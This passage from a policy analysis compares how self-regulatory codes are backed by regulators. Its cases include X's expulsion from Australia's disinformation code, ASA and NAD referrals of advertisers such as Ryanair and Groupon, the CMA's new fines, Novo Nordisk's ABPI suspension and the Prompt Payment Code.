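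### The bill that would have given ACMA powers

In June 2021, more than two years before the expulsion, ACMA had asked for legal powers to demand information from platforms, register and enforce industry codes, and set its own standards if the codes failed. The government published a draft bill along these lines in June 2023. Under the Department of Infrastructure's *Exposure Draft*, ACMA could have set a binding standard if there was no registered code, if the code was deficient, or in exceptional and urgent circumstances. According to iTnews' *X kicked from disinformation code for "serious breach"*, the fine would have been A$2.75 million or 2% of global turnover for breaching a registered code, and A$6.8 million or 5% for breaching a standard, whichever was greater in each case.

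The part of the plan most relevant to X would have let ACMA make rules requiring platforms to keep records and hand them over. ACMA intended to be able to apply these rules to large companies that had not signed the code, so leaving the code or being expelled from it would no longer have ended a company's duty to report. DIGI supported legislation to strengthen ACMA's oversight.

The main objection was that the bill could restrict free speech. Davis thought some of these concerns were overstated but "not without foundation". He argued that ACMA should have no role in deciding what counts as misinformation. In his view, the law should make platforms accountable for all their moderation decisions, but ACMA should only check that they had proper systems for making them.

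The government introduced a revised bill in September 2024 but withdrew it in November because it lacked the votes in the Senate. This left DIGI's code as the only instrument in Australia dealing specifically with misinformation (UTS, 2025).

The failed bill had also delayed changes to the code, because the signatories postponed DIGI's 2024 review until they knew what the law would require. ACMA considered this reasonable but said the delay made a thorough review of reporting and governance more necessary. DIGI opened a consultation on 30 September 2025. According to UTS (2025), the main question in DIGI's discussion paper was whether to remove misinformation from the code and keep only disinformation. That change would make breaches harder to prove, because a user who sees a false polling date can tell that it is wrong but usually cannot tell whether the person who posted it meant to deceive.

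The consultation closed on 3 November 2025. DIGI promised updates on the next steps on the page for its *Australian Code of Practice on Disinformation and Misinformation Review* (2025), but it had not announced an outcome by March 2026.

ACMA continued to monitor the code without new powers, although its 2024 report had called the need for them "more urgent than ever". Its fourth report followed in August 2025. ACMA's *Summary 4th report to government* sets out a more modest plan, which is to keep working with DIGI and the signatories to support "effective voluntary participation". The signatories agreed to report again for 2025.

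### The eSafety Commissioner's penalty

While X was ignoring DIGI's questions, it was in a dispute with a regulator that could fine it. That regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, enforces Australia's Online Safety Act, which lets the commissioner require a platform to report on how it meets basic safety expectations. On 22 February 2023 the commissioner sent Twitter, Inc. 31 questions about child sexual abuse material. The company merged into X Corp. three weeks later.

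X sent its answers on 29 March, the day they were due. It left five questions or sub-questions blank and answered others only in part, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *eSafety Commissioner v X Corp (Civil Penalty)* (2026). The commissioner wrote to X about the gaps on 6 April, and X sent a supplementary response on 5 May.

The commissioner fined X A$610,500, according to Arab News' *Elon Musk's X loses Australia child protection compliance lawsuit*. X did not pay, so the commissioner asked the Federal Court to impose a penalty. X argued that a notice sent to Twitter, Inc. did not bind the company that had absorbed it. According to eSafety's *X Corp penalised after failing to fully comply with transparency notice*, the court rejected this argument in October 2024 and the Full Federal Court dismissed X's appeal in July 2025. On 21 May 2026, more than three years after the original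 deadline, X admitted the breach. The court approved an agreed penalty of A$650,000, and X also agreed to pay A$100,000 towards the commissioner's costs.

The judge said that a penalty close to the maximum of A$687,500 was appropriate so that a large company would not treat it as "a cost of doing business". Whether the penalty achieved this is doubtful, because X paid A$139,500 more than the original fine, plus its own legal fees, but delayed payment for years. The European Commission's fine was far larger, at €120 million.

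X did, however, answer questions when it had a legal duty to. It gave the commissioner a partial report on time and filled in the gaps within about five weeks, before any court had ruled against it. It gave DIGI's sub-committee nothing, even though the sub-committee's questions concerned a single missing tool. Reset said after the expulsion that X cooperates with regulators in proportion to their powers, and the two disputes fit that description. The comparison is imperfect, since few companies would want to be seen refusing questions about child abuse.

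The commissioner could not have stepped in for DIGI, because electoral misinformation falls outside the Online Safety Act.

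## Advertising codes and referral to a regulator in Britain and the United States

Misleading advertising is illegal in Britain and the United States, and in both countries the advertising industry also runs a body that judges complaints about it under a code. If an advertiser ignores this body, the body can refer the case to a public authority that enforces the law against much the same conduct, which DIGI could not do with X.

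British and American advertisers face complaints under the industry's rules whether or not they agreed to follow them, so they cannot resign or be expelled. Both systems refer advertisers to a regulator mainly when they refuse to cooperate.

### How the ASA deals with an advertiser that ignores a ruling

The Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) rules on complaints about adverts in Britain. For non-broadcast adverts, it applies a code written by the Committee of Advertising Practice (CAP), a group of trade bodies. According to the compliance procedures that CAP issued in January 2025, the code also applies to companies that never signed it, because the trade bodies' members, including media owners, write it into the terms on which they accept advertising.

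When the ASA upholds a complaint, it publishes the ruling and asks the advertiser for a written assurance that it will withdraw or amend the advert. If the advertiser does not give one, the ASA can pass the case to CAP's compliance team. The team normally allows only 24 hours to respond, because the advertiser has already had the whole investigation to put its case. After that, the team can ask whoever is carrying the advert to remove it. Amazon Ads, Google, Meta, TikTok and Yahoo have volunteered to act quickly on these requests.

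The ASA relies on publicity when a claim is on the company's own website, where a take-down notice to a platform does not help. ASA's *Codes and rulings* describes a public list of advertisers that keep making the same claims on their sites despite repeated requests to stop, and alerts warning media owners about particular advertisers. CAP can also require repeat offenders to submit their adverts for vetting before publication.

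The Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) cannot fine anyone. The law firm CMS notes that some see it as a "soft" regulator for this reason, although the ASA and the Committee of Advertising Practice had nearly 34,000 adverts changed or withdrawn in 2024, mostly without a formal investigation. If its own sanctions fail, the ASA can refer broadcast adverts to Ofcom, the communications regulator, and other adverts to Trading Standards, the consumer protection service run by local councils. Ofcom licenses broadcasters, so it can act against the channel that shows the advert.

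According to the ASA's *Trading Standards referrals*, the ASA decides whether to refer an advertiser, and Trading Standards decides independently whether to investigate. One service, covering Buckinghamshire and Surrey, handles these referrals and can prosecute or obtain undertakings (formal promises to a regulator), according to a ministerial answer on Parallel Parliament. Trading Standards took over this role from the Office of Fair Trading (OFT), a national consumer and competition authority that has since closed. The two best-documented referrals date from the OFT's time.

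### Ryanair, 2008 to 2009

The ASA referred Ryanair, the budget airline, to the OFT on 9 April 2008. Bucchioni (2008), in *Ryanair flies from the ASA to the OFT*, calls the referral rare and dates the previous one to 2005. He counts nine banned adverts in two years. The Irish Times' *Ryanair referred to OFT over adverts* reports the ASA's own figure of seven breaches, which matches the number of rulings Ryanair disputed.

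The ASA accused Ryanair of exaggerating how many seats were available at the advertised price, leaving taxes and charges out of fares, and hiding restrictions, among other things. Montes (2009), in *Ryanair in the docks before the OFT*, adds that Ryanair had repeatedly refused to say how many flights were available in a £10 seat offer. Ryanair had already referred the ASA to the OFT. In *Refers ASA to UK OFT* (2008), published five days before the ASA's referral, Ryanair accused the ASA of bias and unfair procedures.

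The OFT could ask a court for an injunction against a misleading advert without proving that anyone had been deceived, and a company that disobeyed the injunction would be in contempt of court. The OFT never used this power against Ryanair. On 3 July 2009, almost 15 months after the referral, it announced that the airline had agreed to "voluntary steps". *Ryanair agrees to improve website clarity* (Davies, 2009) reports that the airline would explain its price guarantee, qualify its claims to have the lowest fares where necessary, and make links to optional charges and to the conditions on special offers more prominent.

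CMS Cameron McKenna's *OFT publishes the results of its investigation into Ryanair's advertising practices* says these steps seem to require no more than what every advertiser already has to do. But the agreement covered Ryanair's own website, which was then outside the ASA's remit. The OFT did not make clear whether the airline had given formal undertakings, so outsiders could not tell what would happen if it broke the agreement. Ryanair described the changes as "minor adjustments" and said the OFT had dismissed the ASA's request.

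A code body that refers a company to a regulator and then stops ruling on it can leave the company freer than before. *OFT investigation halts Ryanair ad complaints*, a report in Marketing magazine, reported that the ASA received another 121 complaints about Ryanair during the referral and sent them to the OFT, which filed them without dealing with them. A media lawyer told the magazine that the airline had been "insulated" from criticism for a year. Noel Josephides, a tour operator, complained in Travel Weekly that by the time the OFT acted, the companies under investigation had made their money and their competitors had gone out of business.

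There is little evidence that the referral produced lasting change. Ryanair had altered its website in February 2008, two months before the referral, after a separate OFT campaign against airlines that left compulsory charges out of their prices. The ASA later upheld a complaint about a December 2010 advert that appeared to offer New Year's Eve trips to Dublin from £7, although the fare applied only from January. Travel Weekly reported in *Advertising watchdog upholds Ryanair and lastminute.com complaints* that the ASA also banned a television advert that showed a £19.99 fare beside the words "Summer 2017 on sale now", although the fare did not cover summer flights.

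Still, Ryanair did not defy every ruling. It called the ASA's decision on its "Jab & Go" vaccine adverts "baseless" but said it would comply, according to Fox News' *Ryanair pulling controversial 'Jab and Go' ads*. In July 2012, after enforcement action by the OFT, it was one of 12 airlines that agreed to include debit card surcharges in their headline prices (OFT, 2013). That change was more substantial than anything in the 2009 agreement. It also applied to Ryanair's main competitors, so the airline did not have to show higher prices than they did.

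### Groupon, 2011 to 2012

Groupon sold vouchers for meals, beauty treatments and other services at steep discounts. The ASA referred the company to the OFT in December 2011, after upholding complaints against it 11 times that year and settling another 37 cases informally. From then on, the ASA passed to the OFT any complaint about unfair promotions, unavailable offers or exaggerated savings. Rewording an advert does not solve the problem if a restaurant has sold far more vouchers than it has tables. The ASA argued that the OFT was better placed to deal with the trading practices behind the adverts.

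The OFT produced a result little more than three months after the referral, but the whole inquiry took about eight months. *OFT to investigate Groupon over multiple advertising breaches* (Knapman, 2011) reported that the OFT had been looking into Groupon since July and revealed this only when the ASA announced the referral.

In March 2012 Groupon signed six undertakings. It promised that:

- the original prices it quoted would be accurate, and so would the savings;
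- it would realistically assess whether a merchant could supply the deal;
- customers would see all the limits on a deal before they paid;
- it would have evidence for health and beauty claims;
- its terms would be fair;
- it would follow the law on refunds and cancellation.

SCL's *OFT Action on Groupon Breaches* (2012) reproduces Groupon's unusually frank response. The company admitted, for example, that it had run three-day offers as three consecutive 24-hour ones, which made customers think they had less time than they did. It had three months to make the changes. If it broke an undertaking, the OFT could ask a court for an enforcement order.

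Marketing Week's *Groupon changes marketing after OFT probe* reported that complaints about Groupon's adverts had risen faster in the three months after the referral. But the ASA's annual report for 2012 described a "wholesale shift" in how daily-deal companies advertised, and a fall in complaints. The OFT had helped to spread the effect by telling Groupon's competitors that the undertakings set "a clear standard for the entire sector", as MoneySavingExpert (2012) reported. However, the ASA was crediting its own work, and Groupon said it had begun checking the original prices in June 2011, before the OFT's inquiry opened.

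Not all of the improvement lasted. In 2018 the ASA upheld a complaint about a pair of shoes that Groupon advertised at 84% off. According to the ASA's *Groupon Goods Global GmbH*, the company had calculated the discount from an out-of-date retail price, although accurate price comparisons were the first thing it had promised in 2012. Three years later, long after the OFT's three months of close monitoring had ended, its successor, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), investigated Groupon over refunds and inaccurate descriptions. The CMA's *Groupon commits to offer refunds and improve customer service* records that the company was "potentially in breach" of the 2012 undertakings. The CMA threatened court action, and six months after opening the case it obtained refunds for some customers and new undertakings. This time Groupon also had to appoint a compliance officer and report regularly.

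Groupon's referral achieved more than Ryanair's in almost every respect. The ASA had many more rulings and settled cases to support it, the OFT was already investigating, and Groupon wanted to cooperate. The OFT also obtained published promises that another authority could still use against the company nine years later.

### The National Advertising Division and its closed referrals

The ASA's American counterpart is the National Advertising Division (NAD), part of the non-profit BBB National Programs. Many of its cases begin when a company challenges a competitor's advertising, though NAD also opens some itself. Taking part is voluntary, but NAD can send the case file to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal law against deceptive advertising. An official quoted by LexBlog gave two grounds for referral: the advertiser does not file a substantive response, or it does not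 comply with a decision by NAD or its appeal board within a reasonable time. The FTC judges the advertising claim itself so, unlike in cases against companies that falsely claim to follow a code, it does not need to show that the company ever promised to follow NAD's rules.

Olshan's *NAD Expands Its Referral Processes to Include Attorneys General* cites a reported 97% rate of compliance with NAD's decisions. NAD's parent body describes the participation rate only as "a high percentage". Most referrals concern companies that never took part, and the compliance rate may not include them.

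In an article for BBB National Programs, Alexander Goldman, a lawyer at NAD, counted the outcomes of closed referrals, excluding those where the FTC had no jurisdiction.

| Outcome after referral to the FTC | 2015–2016 | 2017–2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Advertiser returned to NAD | 9 | 4 |
| Advertiser changed or dropped the advertising | 5 | 9 |
| FTC investigated, then took no further action | 1 | 2 |
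| FTC took no action | 4 | 4 |
| **Total closed cases** | **19** | **19** |

Goldman concludes that the FTC resolved 15 of the 19 cases in each period, or 79%. He was writing to persuade advertisers to take part, and he defines "resolved" generously. He includes three cases that the FTC looked into and dropped, and 13 in which the advertiser merely agreed to go back to NAD, which might then have ruled either way. The advertising is known to have changed in 14 of the 38 cases. Even so, the FTC took some action in 30, far more than most companies would expect from a busy federal agency.

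The FTC usually did not have to do much. The Coldest Water, a drinks-bottle company, ignored NAD's questions about social media videos that featured its products without any sign that they were endorsements. According to Frankfurt Kurnit's *What Happens When NAD Refers a Matter to the FTC*, the FTC told the company about the referral, and within a month it had agreed to cooperate with NAD. Mondaq's *FTC Sends Advertisers Back to NAD* describes two similar cases, one of them about a claim that a probiotic stopped "urgent diarrhea". Two months after NAD referred Conair, the company agreed to stop calling its Cuisinart range "The Most Trusted Name in the Kitchen".

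The case of COORGA Nutraceuticals is at the other extreme. The company claimed that its supplement eliminated grey hair, and NAD referred it to the FTC on 20 December 2013. The FTC sued COORGA in federal court in Wyoming on 13 May 2015, almost 17 months later. On 23 September 2016 the FTC announced that the defendants had agreed to injunctions and would pay $391,335, and it publicly credited NAD with the referral. The FTC's phone calls therefore carry a real threat of a lawsuit, but a company willing to fight can keep a case going for almost three years.

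The FTC sometimes declines to act on a referral. In February 2020 NAD referred ConsumerTrack after a competitor complained that its adverts for a "Free Credit Score" did not properly disclose that customers had to take out a subscription. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC's April Closing Letters* reported that the FTC had closed the matter by 2 April, citing "resource allocation and enforcement priorities" among its reasons. That November the FTC took no action over a supplement advertised as a "breakthrough solution" for belly fat. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC's Recent Responses to NAD Referrals* (2020) concludes that a company that ignores NAD can be almost certain of a referral, but much less certain that the FTC will act on it.

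### Why a backstop can work without much use, and when it stops working

Suppose a company makes an extra $50,000 from a false claim, and an FTC investigation would cost it $500,000 in legal fees and lost business. Ignoring NAD is worthwhile only if the chance of an investigation is below 10%. At 20%, the expected cost is $100,000, twice the gain. The FTC can therefore decline to investigate most referrals and still make cooperation the better choice, as long as an investigation costs a company much more than cooperating with NAD.

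The relevant measure is how often the FTC acts after a company has refused. By Goldman's figures, the FTC closed about ten of NAD's referrals a year, few enough for it to read every file. An FTC official told LexBlog's audience that the chief of staff of the advertising division handled most of them personally. The FTC's response would look negligible against the total volume of American advertising, but a company deciding whether to answer NAD's letter would have seen that the FTC followed up about four in five referrals. This distinction matters to Ayres and Braithwaite's argument that a tough regulator seldom needs to use its toughest powers, because an unused power remains credible only if the regulator has not ignored repeated refusals.

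Companies familiar with the system are also more likely to cooperate. Two-thirds of the companies that NAD referred in 2017 and 2018 had never been through one of its cases. Large advertisers that appear regularly may want to use NAD against a competitor one day, which gives them a reason to respect its decisions that has little to do with the FTC. A newcomer may not realize that it should answer NAD's letter until the FTC contacts it.

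The arrangement can also break down. If the FTC follows up fewer referrals, refusing becomes safer, and more companies refuse. The same few staff then have more referrals to handle and pursue an even smaller share of them. Advertisers' lawyers can see this happening because the FTC publishes its closing letters.

In May 2026, NAD referred the maker of a supplement containing the molecule NAD+ to regulators. *National Advertising Division refers Iron Rock NAD+ claims to regulators* (NutraIngredients, 2026) quotes an observer who described "a noted lack of action on NAD referrals" at the FTC and said companies now consider this when deciding whether to participate. This is one practitioner's impression. Goldman's figures end in 2018, so they cannot confirm it, and the reported 97% compliance rate does not suggest a collapse in compliance.

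NAD has also begun referring some advertisers to state attorneys general, who enforce consumer law in their own states, and to the platforms that carry the adverts. In March 2025 it referred Afloia, which sells air purifiers, to the FTC and platforms. According to BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Division Refers Afloia Direct to FTC, Platforms* (2025), Afloia had agreed to drop its claims to meet a filter standard, then failed to answer when NAD asked whether it had done so. Olshan reports that Meta and other platforms have responded promptly to such referrals. A platform can remove an advert without a lawsuit, but the advertiser can still make the claim on its own website.

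British experience suggests that these intermediate steps produce much of the compliance. Mondaq's *Received an adverse ASA decision* says that an ASA ruling has occasionally led to action by Trading Standards or the CMA, but that most advertisers have not worried much about this. If so, fear of referral cannot explain most of the 34,000 adverts changed or withdrawn in 2024. Publicity and the prospect of losing advertising space are more likely reasons, and many breaches are mistakes that cost little to fix. Referral matters most for a company like Ryanair, which seemed to enjoy the publicity and sold its flights through its own website.

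### The CMA's power to fine

For most of this period, British consumer authorities had to go to court to force a company to comply with the law. Since April 2025, the CMA can itself decide that a company has broken consumer law and fine it up to 10% of its global turnover, as Pinsent Masons explains. These powers cover many of the same practices as the advertising code, because CAP's rules closely follow the law. A company that loses a case at the ASA has therefore probably also broken the law, and the CMA can use the published ruling to identify what to investigate.

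The CMA issued its first fine under the new regime in December 2025, when it fined Euro Car Parks £473,000 for ignoring formal demands for information. At that point the CMA had not opened an investigation into how the company treated customers, but it has since opened a full one. CMS's *Car park operator gets a ticket* reports that the company appealed and does not have to pay until the court decides. When X ignored DIGI's questions, its only penalty was losing its status as a signatory.

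The CMA imposed the first fine for an actual breach of consumer law in April 2026. It fined the company behind the AA and BSM driving schools £4.2 million for adding fees late in the booking process and ordered about £760,000 in refunds, according to White & Case's *Hidden fees, real consequences*. Wiggin reports that in June Marks Electrical agreed to pay £720,000 for putting paid extras in customers' baskets without their consent, and StubHub UK agreed to pay £889,200 for not showing compulsory fees upfront. Both amounts were reduced by 40% because the companies settled.

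By mid-October 2026 the CMA had opened 20 investigations and settled seven. Cochrane (2026), in *Direct consumer enforcement*, puts the fines since April at more than £11.8 million and the compensation for customers at more than £2.3 million. All seven settlements came from a group of eight pricing cases that the CMA had opened in November 2025, so each took less than a year, whereas the OFT had needed almost 15 months to obtain "voluntary steps" from Ryanair. In the eighth case, the CMA (2026) provisionally found on 19 November that the ticket seller viagogo had hidden compulsory costs.

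The CMA still uses gentler methods alongside fines. Ashurst's *Lessons from the first year of the new consumer enforcement regime* counts more than 150 advisory letters to businesses and 14 investigations in that year. Trading Standards, not the CMA, is still the ASA's official backstop for adverts outside broadcasting. The CMA fined these companies for breaking consumer law, and it can also fine an advertiser that the ASA has never contacted.

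Ryanair is now also testing the new system. On 10 June 2026 the CMA opened an investigation into the fee the airline charges parents to sit next to their children, and into whether the first price customers see includes it. CMA's *Ryanair* (2026) records that the airline went to the High Court in August to challenge the CMA's demands for information. The court refused to suspend them in the meantime and scheduled the hearing for 24 to 26 November. The CMA has made no finding about the fee.

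## Suspension by the code's own body: British medicines promotion and late payment

Unlike the ASA's code, two British codes have members, and the bodies that run them can suspend a company and readmit it once it complies. Novo Nordisk, the Danish maker of the weight-loss drugs Saxenda and Wegovy, spent two years suspended from its British trade association. In less than ten months, 66 businesses lost their status as signatories of the Prompt Payment Code for paying suppliers late. Balfour Beatty, Persimmon Homes and others later regained it.

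### Novo Nordisk's free course

The Association of the British Pharmaceutical Industry (ABPI) has had a code on promoting prescription medicines since 1958, and its members must follow it. A separate body, the Prescription Medicines Code of Practice Authority (PMCPA), hears complaints.

In June 2021 an anonymous health professional sent the PMCPA a screenshot from LinkedIn of a training company advertising a free weight management webinar to pharmacies. According to the company's website, Novo Nordisk was paying. According to PMCPA's *Case AUTH/3525/6/21* (2025), Novo Nordisk had agreed to sponsor training for up to 13,000 health professionals at £13.70 each, or about £178,000 in all. Participants could also get a free "patient group direction" for Saxenda, a written instruction that lets a pharmacist, for example, supply a drug without an individual prescription. The direction normally cost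 £79. By July 2021, 4,399 people had completed the course and 599 had activated the direction.

Novo Nordisk denied every allegation and called the complaint malicious and "grossly defamatory". It said that it had kept at arm's length from the course and had taken legal advice. It also said that it wanted to support responsible use of the drug because it had come across weight-loss clinics whose staff lacked training. But the slides and the contract with the training company, which Novo Nordisk gave to the PMCPA, badly damaged its defence. Under the contract, Novo Nordisk would attend training sessions and receive the names of participants to follow up. Only two of the webinar's slides covered alternatives to Saxenda. Another was titled "Pricing and Potential Profit", and all four case studies included the question "Suitable for Saxenda?" about the patient. At the appeal, the company accepted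 that the webinar would not have complied with the code if Novo Nordisk had made it.

The LinkedIn post was not enough to prove most of this, and the page it linked to did disclose the sponsorship. The visible part of the breach started the case, but documents held only by the company and its partner showed how serious the breach was.

Novo Nordisk accepted two of the breaches the PMCPA's panel found and appealed against the rest. The Appeal Board upheld all the findings under appeal in September 2022, including a breach of Clause 2, which covers conduct that discredits the industry. PMCPA's *Public reprimand for Novo Nordisk* (2022) criticised the company's "wide-ranging lack of understanding" of the code.

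### The route to suspension and back

The Appeal Board also reported the company to the ABPI's board, which can impose a suspension only with a majority of at least 75%. In October 2022 most of the board members present wanted to suspend Novo Nordisk immediately, but they fell short of 75%. The board asked the PMCPA to audit the company first. After the audit, it appeared to board members that the company was only then starting to put proper compliance procedures in place. In March 2023 they voted unanimously for a two-year suspension, almost 21 months after the complaint.

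The case was awkward for the ABPI because its president, Pinder Sahota, also ran Novo Nordisk's British business. He stepped down before the final decision, and the ABPI said he did so to keep the case from becoming a distraction.

The ABPI said this was the eighth time in 40 years that its board had imposed such a serious sanction. Novo Nordisk lost its seat on the board, its places in working groups and its access to ABPI information and briefings. It could still sell its drugs and, unlike X after its expulsion in Australia, it remained subject to the code.

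Under the terms of the suspension, the PMCPA would audit Novo Nordisk again in late 2023 and late 2024. The company had to submit its materials for vetting and report on its progress every quarter, and the board could still expel it.

The board considered the first re-audit in April 2024, 13 months into the suspension. It acknowledged progress but questioned the company's culture, its urgency and whether its global management had taken the matter seriously enough. The second re-audit and a presentation by the company persuaded the board, which voted unanimously on 11 March 2025 to restore full membership, with no conditions or extra monitoring. The suspension ended four days later.

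### Payments that came to light during the suspension

The code also requires drug companies to publish what they pay to health professionals, healthcare organisations and patient groups. In November 2023 Novo Nordisk told the PMCPA that it had failed to disclose some of these payments. PMCPA's *Public reprimand for Novo Nordisk* (2024) values them at about £7.8 million between 2020 and 2022, or 10% to 14% of each year's total. The money went to more than 150 recipients, mostly healthcare organisations. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Novo Nordisk reprimanded for failing to disclose payments of almost £8m* (2024) reports about 500 payments and 16 breached clauses. The company said the payments were for legitimate activities and that human error had put them in the wrong categories in its finance systems.

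The Appeal Board wanted to encourage companies to investigate themselves and own up, though it noted that a complaint had partly prompted this admission. It publicly reprimanded Novo Nordisk but did not order another audit because one was already due that October.

More rulings followed. PMCPA's *Advert* (2024) concerned a misleading statement by a senior Novo Nordisk executive in a 2022 Sunday Times article. In February 2025, weeks before the company's return, the PMCPA (2025) publicised another Clause 2 breach over undisclosed or inaccurately disclosed payments. A company spokesman quoted in LBC's *Novo Nordisk reprimanded for allegedly failing to disclose payments* said that most of the payments in a later disclosure case had been part of the 2023 admission.

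The first complaint had uncovered little of the problem. The undisclosed payments, £7.8 million in total, were more than 40 times the agreed funding for the course. Both the payments and the newspaper article predate the suspension, so they do not show that Novo Nordisk broke the code again while it was supposed to be reforming.

### What the medicines regulator did

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) enforces the law on medicines advertising and can use civil and criminal sanctions. The PMCPA's *Memorandum of Understanding*, agreed with the MHRA and the ABPI in 2005, makes self-regulation the first way of dealing with complaints. The MHRA normally stays out of cases the PMCPA is investigating, but it can act if there are serious public health concerns or "if self regulation fails". The PMCPA's *How we fit with other regulatory bodies* still describes much the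 same division of responsibilities.

Under the memorandum, the PMCPA would no longer accept responsibility for an expelled company. It would refer future complaints about the company to the MHRA, a regulator with legal powers.

The MHRA said in *FOI 23/726* (2023), a reply to a freedom of information request, that it had no list of criteria for when self-regulation fails and decided case by case. After a serious breach of the code, the agency may check a company's compliance processes or scrutinise its promotional materials.

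Days after the suspension, the MHRA said it was reviewing the PMCPA's investigation and called the review standard practice. Endpoints News' *Novo Nordisk remains under UK scrutiny as MHRA conducts its own review* quotes a spokesperson who called the situation "incredibly rare" and praised the ABPI for its "swift and proportionate action", although the process had taken 21 months.

The MHRA does not seem to have punished Novo Nordisk that year. In December 2023, BMJ Group's *Experts have filed over a dozen complaints about online adverts for Wegovy* reported that the agency had issued no sanctions for prescription drugs in five years. It had asked for changes to weight-loss adverts in 16 cases between June 2022 and July 2023, each time after an outside complaint. The agency may have pressed Novo Nordisk privately, since its policy is to negotiate first, but that record would have given companies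 little reason to fear its formal powers.

### The critics and the industry's reply

Piotr Ozieranski of the University of Bath and Shai Mulinari of Lund University have been the system's most persistent critics. The University of Bath's *Self-regulation of pharma industry marketing is unsustainable and failing patients* summarises their analysis of the Novo Nordisk case and the earlier case of Astellas, a Japanese company that the ABPI suspended for a year in 2016, partly for promoting a prostate cancer drug to more patients than its licence covered. Ozieranski and Mulinari said that most of the health professionals and organisations exposed to the two companies' marketing had tacitly accepted it. They wanted hospitals, universities and medical bodies to reconsider their ties with offenders, as the Royal Colleges of Physicians and General Practitioners had done when they ended partnerships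 with Novo Nordisk and returned outstanding grants. They also wanted investigators to check whether a known breach pointed to wider misconduct. The undisclosed payments were later a good example of this, and *Broken beyond repair* (Ozieranski and Mulinari, 2024) uses the case to argue for a "Sunshine Act", a law requiring companies to disclose such payments.

The process has also been criticised as slow. Mulinari and Ozieranski found that the average complaint took less than three months in 2004 and more than eight and a half in 2021, according to BMJ Group's *Delays allow problematic practices to carry on for many months*. Novo Nordisk gave its undertaking to the PMCPA's panel exactly a year after the complaint in its case, and six months after the sponsorship agreement was due to end. The BMJ also pointed out that several PMCPA rulings since 2019 against Novo Nordisk's marketing of Saxenda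 had not deterred the company.

Alex Fell, the PMCPA's director, blamed the delays on a growing number of increasingly complex complaints and said tackling them was "our highest priority". The ABPI raised its complaint-related charges by more than 40% to help clear the backlog. Fell also agreed with the academics that health professionals have an important role in responding to sanctions. Mulinari and Ozieranski (2023), in *Authors’ reply to Fell*, answered that professionals would need to know more about what the companies had done.

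The two sides draw opposite conclusions from the number of complaints. Ozieranski, Mulinari and colleagues (2025) report in *Self-regulation of UK's pharmaceutical industry* that the PMCPA received 149 in 2023, while its counterparts received 103 in Switzerland, 59 in Sweden and 22 in Germany. The ABPI takes the high figure as evidence that its system works. It might equally mean that companies behave worse in Britain, that the British code is stricter or that complaining is easier there, so the count doesn't show which side is right.

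They disagree about the readmission too. In the ABPI's announcement (2025), its chief executive, Richard Torbett, said that Novo Nordisk's peers had rightly held it accountable and that it had "responded positively and actively". According to the abstract of *Self-regulation of UK's pharmaceutical industry*, the decision to take the company back "reflects systemic failures". The details of the audits are confidential, according to Fierce Pharma's *Novo Nordisk accepted back into UK pharma group*, so outsiders have no good way to judge who is right.

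### The Prompt Payment Code

Late payment is much easier to measure than a compliance culture. Signatories of the Prompt Payment Code promised to pay 95% of all supplier invoices within 60 days. A company with 10,000 invoices could therefore pay at most 500 of them late without breaching the code.

The Chartered Institute of Credit Management (CICM), a professional body, ran the Prompt Payment Code for the government's business department. It could not issue fines, as Payment Expert's *UK big business continues to fail on Prompt Payment Code* (2019) points out. The Irish News' *Screwfix and BT among 18 companies shamed for late payments* (2019) reports that suspended companies could no longer use government branding or call themselves signatories.

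The CICM did not have to wait for suppliers to complain, which was important because a small supplier may not dare to accuse its biggest customer. New rules required large companies to publish data on how they paid their suppliers (Martin, 2019, *Vodafone and Rolls Royce among large firms suspended from Prompt Payment Code*). Philip King, the CICM's chief executive, said it would challenge any signatory whose figures suggested a breach (The Construction Index, *Late paying construction companies suspended from Prompt Payment Code*). Because the law required publication, a large company could not hide its record by leaving the code.

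The CICM announced its first large round of penalties in April 2019. It removed five businesses that had offered no plan to improve and suspended 12 that had promised changes, including Rolls-Royce and Vodafone, according to PYMNTS's *Rolls-Royce, Vodafone Among Prompt Payment Code Violators*. In July it named 18 more, including BT, Prudential and Screwfix. Credit Connect's *Twenty more businesses suspended from Prompt Payment Code* (2019) reports a third round in November, which included IBM and Unilever. Every business in that round had already sent in a plan. Eleven more suspensions followed in February 2020, according to Treasury Today (2020). Shell UK and the software company Bottomline Technologies missed the deadline for a plan, according to the Small Business Commissioner's *More businesses penalised for failing to pay suppliers on time*.

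Some of these breaches may have resulted partly from how the CICM measured compliance. Rolls-Royce said it received a large volume of invoices from big suppliers and had fallen below the standard after losing credit for treating small suppliers better. If so, its small suppliers, whom the code was mainly meant to help, may have been paid on time.

To return, a suspended business had to carry out its plan within an agreed period, and the CICM would remove it if it failed. The transport company Go-Ahead returned after its figures for the latest reporting period met the 95% standard, according to *Rolls-Royce named and shamed over late supplier payments*. The CICM also obtained an assurance about future conduct, but it did not require two years of audits, so a business could return about as soon as it had good figures.

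The Construction Index's *More slow payers thrown off Prompt Payment Code* names nine construction businesses that were reinstated within a couple of months. Balfour Beatty, Engie Services, Laing O'Rourke and Persimmon Homes had all been suspended in the April 2019 round. Two parts of the Kier group were back while two others remained suspended, so a group's best-performing subsidiary could not secure reinstatement for the rest. These nine cases do not establish a reinstatement rate for the whole code, because they come from one industry and the list does not show how many suspended businesses never returned.

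In December 2024 the Fair Payment Code replaced the Prompt Payment Code. The Small Business Commissioner, a public official, runs it and grants bronze, silver and gold awards. Bronze keeps the old standard of paying 95% of invoices within 60 days, while gold requires 95% within 30. Prompt payers benefit from the awards, but slow payers can choose not to apply. In July 2025 the government proposed letting the commissioner fine large companies that persistently pay late. This power would come from legislation, so it could apply to companies that had never signed either code.

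### Whether suspension caused the improvement

Membership was probably worth more to Novo Nordisk than to the late payers. The ABPI lobbies on medicines policy, and the company, which had once supplied the association's president, no longer had access to its briefings. A drug company also depends on doctors' trust, and the royal colleges' decisions showed that it could lose some of that too. The Prompt Payment Code offered little more than a badge, and hardly any customers choose a company, such as a jet engine maker, because it pays its invoices on time.

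A company that buys £1 billion of goods and services a year can hold on to about £82 million of extra cash by paying 30 days later. Losing a badge alone is unlikely to persuade a company to give that up. But complying would have cost much less for a company only slightly below 95%, and bad publicity might have been enough to persuade it.

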